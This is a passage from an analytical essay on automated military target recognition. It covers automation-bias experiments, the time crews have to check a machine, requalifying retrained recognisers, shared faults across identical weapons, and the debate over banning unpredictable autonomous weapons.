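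Testers can detect a recogniser's reliance on missing identification friend or foe (IFF) replies by measuring its error rate separately for friendly aircraft that don't reply. Designers can prevent this reliance by excluding IFF from the recogniser's inputs. This sacrifices some accuracy, because a missing reply is useful evidence when IFF is working well. A written rule can take missing replies into account after the recogniser has classified the aircraft, and give them less weight when the equipment is faulty. IFF aboard USS Gettysburg had been unreliable for weeks, so a rule that still treated a missing reply as strong evidence would have led to the same mistake the crew made.

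A second recogniser that learned from the same pictures as the first is a weaker check than it seems, because both may fail to recognise the same kinds of aircraft. An independent check should use a different source of information, such as a second radar in another place or the aircraft carrier's count of its jets still in the air.

### What experiments say about human approval

Requiring a person to approve each shot assumes that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, largely because people presume that a human will still exercise judgment. Experimental support for that presumption is mixed.

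*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for a comparable group of the public.

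Those percentages are shares of all the trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's and didn't need to change. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each and AI advice in four of every nine cases, counting every trial with advice would give about 524, close to the published count of 516.

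The Aegis system on the Vincennes recorded the right data about Flight 655 but did not identify it as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless describe the crew as another case of people rejecting a machine that was right.

People were far more suggestible in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave them advice that they didn't know was random. When the advice contradicted their answer, they reversed it 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

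The most likely reason for the difference is that the cadets, on the easy aircraft, could see the features they needed and compare them with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of something they had seen for less than a second. The Patriot crews of 2003 were closer to Holbrook's participants, since they saw a symbol on a screen rather than the aircraft itself.

People can misjudge a target even when they can see the evidence for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed Australian officer cadets videos of a possible attacker, with correct labels, wrong labels or none. The labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets shot, though groups of 54 and 27 were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The object the possible attacker held mattered much more. In one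 clear-video condition with wrong labels, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when the object was a rifle and 32 percent when it was an oddly shaped camera. An unfamiliar object can mislead both the recogniser and the person checking it, so their errors are not fully independent.

### Experts, and trust that builds up

Experts doing their own jobs might be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging.

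Radiologists are a troubling exception. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced.

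Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a recogniser more accurate can therefore improve safety less than expected. Suppose a recogniser gets one identification in 100 wrong and the crew catches 90 percent of those errors, leaving one uncaught error in every 1,000 identifications. An improved version gets only one in 1,000 wrong, but the crew has come to trust it and catches only half of its errors, leaving one uncaught error in every 2,000. The recogniser's error rate has fallen by 90 percent, but the rate of uncaught errors has fallen by only half.

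The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They were reluctant to follow the algorithm, especially when many civilians might die, according to the abstract on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the algorithm, but more detailed information eliminated the difference.

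He warns that it is one study with clear limits. Willingness to approve a strike also differs from skill at catching mistakes. If a detailed explanation makes people more willing to approve both correct and incorrect strikes, it hasn't made the weapon safer.

The West Point experiment measured how often people acted on a machine's bad advice, but not how often they failed to act when the machine gave no advice. The second error matters more for automatic weapons, because a supervisor in automatic mode must veto a shot to stop it.

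### Time and information to disagree

A crew can disagree usefully only if it has time to check something. The time available is roughly

(distance at detection − distance at which they must fire) / speed.

If a crew detects an object at 30 kilometres and must fire by the time it is 10 kilometres away, the crew has 80 seconds if the object travels at 250 metres a second but only 20 seconds at 1,000. A radio call to headquarters that takes 30 seconds is therefore a safeguard only against the slower object.

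Pressure makes people rely on the machine even when they could check it. In an experiment with pathologists' images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased reliance on AI advice and made the resulting errors worse, although the AI improved performance overall. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people looking for undersea threats, found that fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms.

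Workload can also use up the time available for checking targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that produces 50 targets a day, where human analysts might have found 100 in a year. An officer who spent 20 minutes checking each target would need almost 17 hours a day.

An air defence crew needs information that doesn't come from the recogniser's own conclusion, such as the object's speed and altitude trend, the state of IFF and the data link, and a list of friendly flights still due. A confidence score is less useful because it repeats the conclusion with a number attached. The crew should also be able to see what the software has filtered out because, as War on the Rocks (2026) argues, commanders can't weigh an option that never reaches them.

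When there is no time for any of this, a commander can still decide beforehand where automatic fire is allowed, for how long and against which kinds of object. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence it. Adding such points would give people more control than a veto they have two seconds to use.

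### Surprises, retesting and shared faults

Surprise scenarios teach crews where a machine fails, but this assumes it will keep failing in the same situations. Hawley argues that crews should build trust through experience, one kind of situation at a time. Retraining the machine can change where it fails and make that experience out of date. A crew that has learned to doubt one version's missile labels may face a new version that identifies missiles correctly but confuses drones with helicopters.

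Each new version would therefore need new scenarios built around its own errors, and crews would have to practise those scenarios before using it. This training could be slow. According to Hawley, the Patriot unit that tested PDB-6 trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and still wasn't ready. An army that updated its recogniser every month would go through about ten versions in that time.

Frequent updates make requalification less trustworthy too. A test at 95 percent confidence has a 5 percent chance of passing a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. If an army tested 12 such models in a year, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one passed. The chance of passing by luck also grows if developers keep making small changes to a failed model and resubmitting it. Testers should count every attempt and require stronger evidence as the number grows.

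Militaries can fairly object that slow updates leave known faults in service and give the enemy time to exploit them. One compromise is to match the testing to what an update can do. A new rule that only blocks shots can't cause the weapon to fire at a friend, so it could reach troops after a short test, although it might let an enemy through. Anything that could produce a new shot, including any retrained recogniser, would wait for full requalification. Earlier evidence for the stops and monitors would still be valid if nobody had changed them or the hardware they control.

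Sharing information about defects becomes more urgent when every copy of a weapon runs the same model. In the Lohatlha case, ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, but a learned fault would have been present in all 48.

Weapons that fail independently and weapons that share a fault can have the same average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day. If they share a fault triggered by a condition that occurs on one day in 100, they may all work for months and then all fail on the same day. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomy policy, warned about such simultaneous failures in a 2016 paper on the operational risk of autonomous weapons.

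The shared model also has an advantage, since one good report can lead to a correction for every user. The report would have to include the model's version, the sensor recordings and what the crew saw. Reports of near misses would be as useful as reports of accidents. They would also have to reach foreign buyers; South Africa apparently never heard about the pin that had failed abroad.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing details of what fools the recogniser, because an enemy could use them to fool it deliberately. Users could share the details confidentially and give one office the power to withdraw every copy from service at once. In wartime, however, doing so might leave troops without air defence. Keeping a second model trained on different data would reduce that risk, but both models would need testing.

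### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and events follow too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these "normal accidents". Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns, and Scharre applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons.

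Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that do dangerous work with few accidents. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples. People in these organisations stay wary, notice small problems and correct them before they grow. Hawley thought Patriot units did not qualify, and noted that several high-reliability organisations had to build cultures that put them at odds with their parent services.

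The two views conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on how often the risky event occurs. If each flight has a one in 20,500 chance of fratricide, the chance of at least one fratricide in 41,000 flights is 86 percent. If the chance per flight is one in a million, that falls to 4 percent. Discipline can't eliminate the risk, but it could make a likely wartime accident unlikely.

An inspector could have found the sheared pin, so that accident is hardly an example of unforeseeable complexity. The loss of Nathan White's F/A-18 fits Perrow's argument better because it arose from a safeguard, the rule that kept launchers on standby. Every monitor and approval step added to a learned weapon creates more interactions like this. Even the X-62A bounced near its altitude limits because the pilot and the monitor were counteracting each other.

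High reliability is harder to achieve when a weapon's behaviour is learned. The carrier deck crews that Hawley holds up as a model practise the same movements every day with equipment whose behaviour they know. Good habits on a carrier's deck also don't automatically spread to other ships. The jets that Gettysburg fired on were returning to a carrier.

### Bounding unpredictable weapons or banning them

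The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has urged governments since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and requiring that people be able to supervise and intervene.

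The American approach is to test such weapons, limit them and let senior officials judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice it overlaps a good deal with the ICRC's approach, since both limit where and when a weapon can operate. They differ most over a weapon that nobody yet knows how to test. The ICRC's rule would prohibit it if users couldn't predict its effects. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual doesn't cover systems that learn by trial and error, but it doesn't ban them either.

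Supporters of a ban can point out that no practical number of trials would prove a learned recogniser safe, and that officials can waive a review in wartime. A ban also doesn't depend on a tired operator spotting the one wrong label in a thousand.

Opponents of a ban answer that people make these mistakes too. If a weapon with learned behaviour killed fewer friendly troops and civilians than the crew it replaced, banning it could lead to more deaths, and an enemy might not obey the ban. Supporting this argument requires measuring the weapon against a well-trained crew in the same conditions. The experiments on human approval don't do this, because they measure how people respond to advice, not how a whole weapon performs.

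It also matters whether a rule requires a weapon's behaviour or its effects to be predictable. Nobody can say exactly which way a drone with learned behaviour will turn, but its effects on civilians are easy to predict if it can't leave an empty stretch of sea, and much less so if it is flying over a town. A rule about effects would therefore have to cover each use of a weapon as well as its design, and someone would have to apply it again after every retraining.
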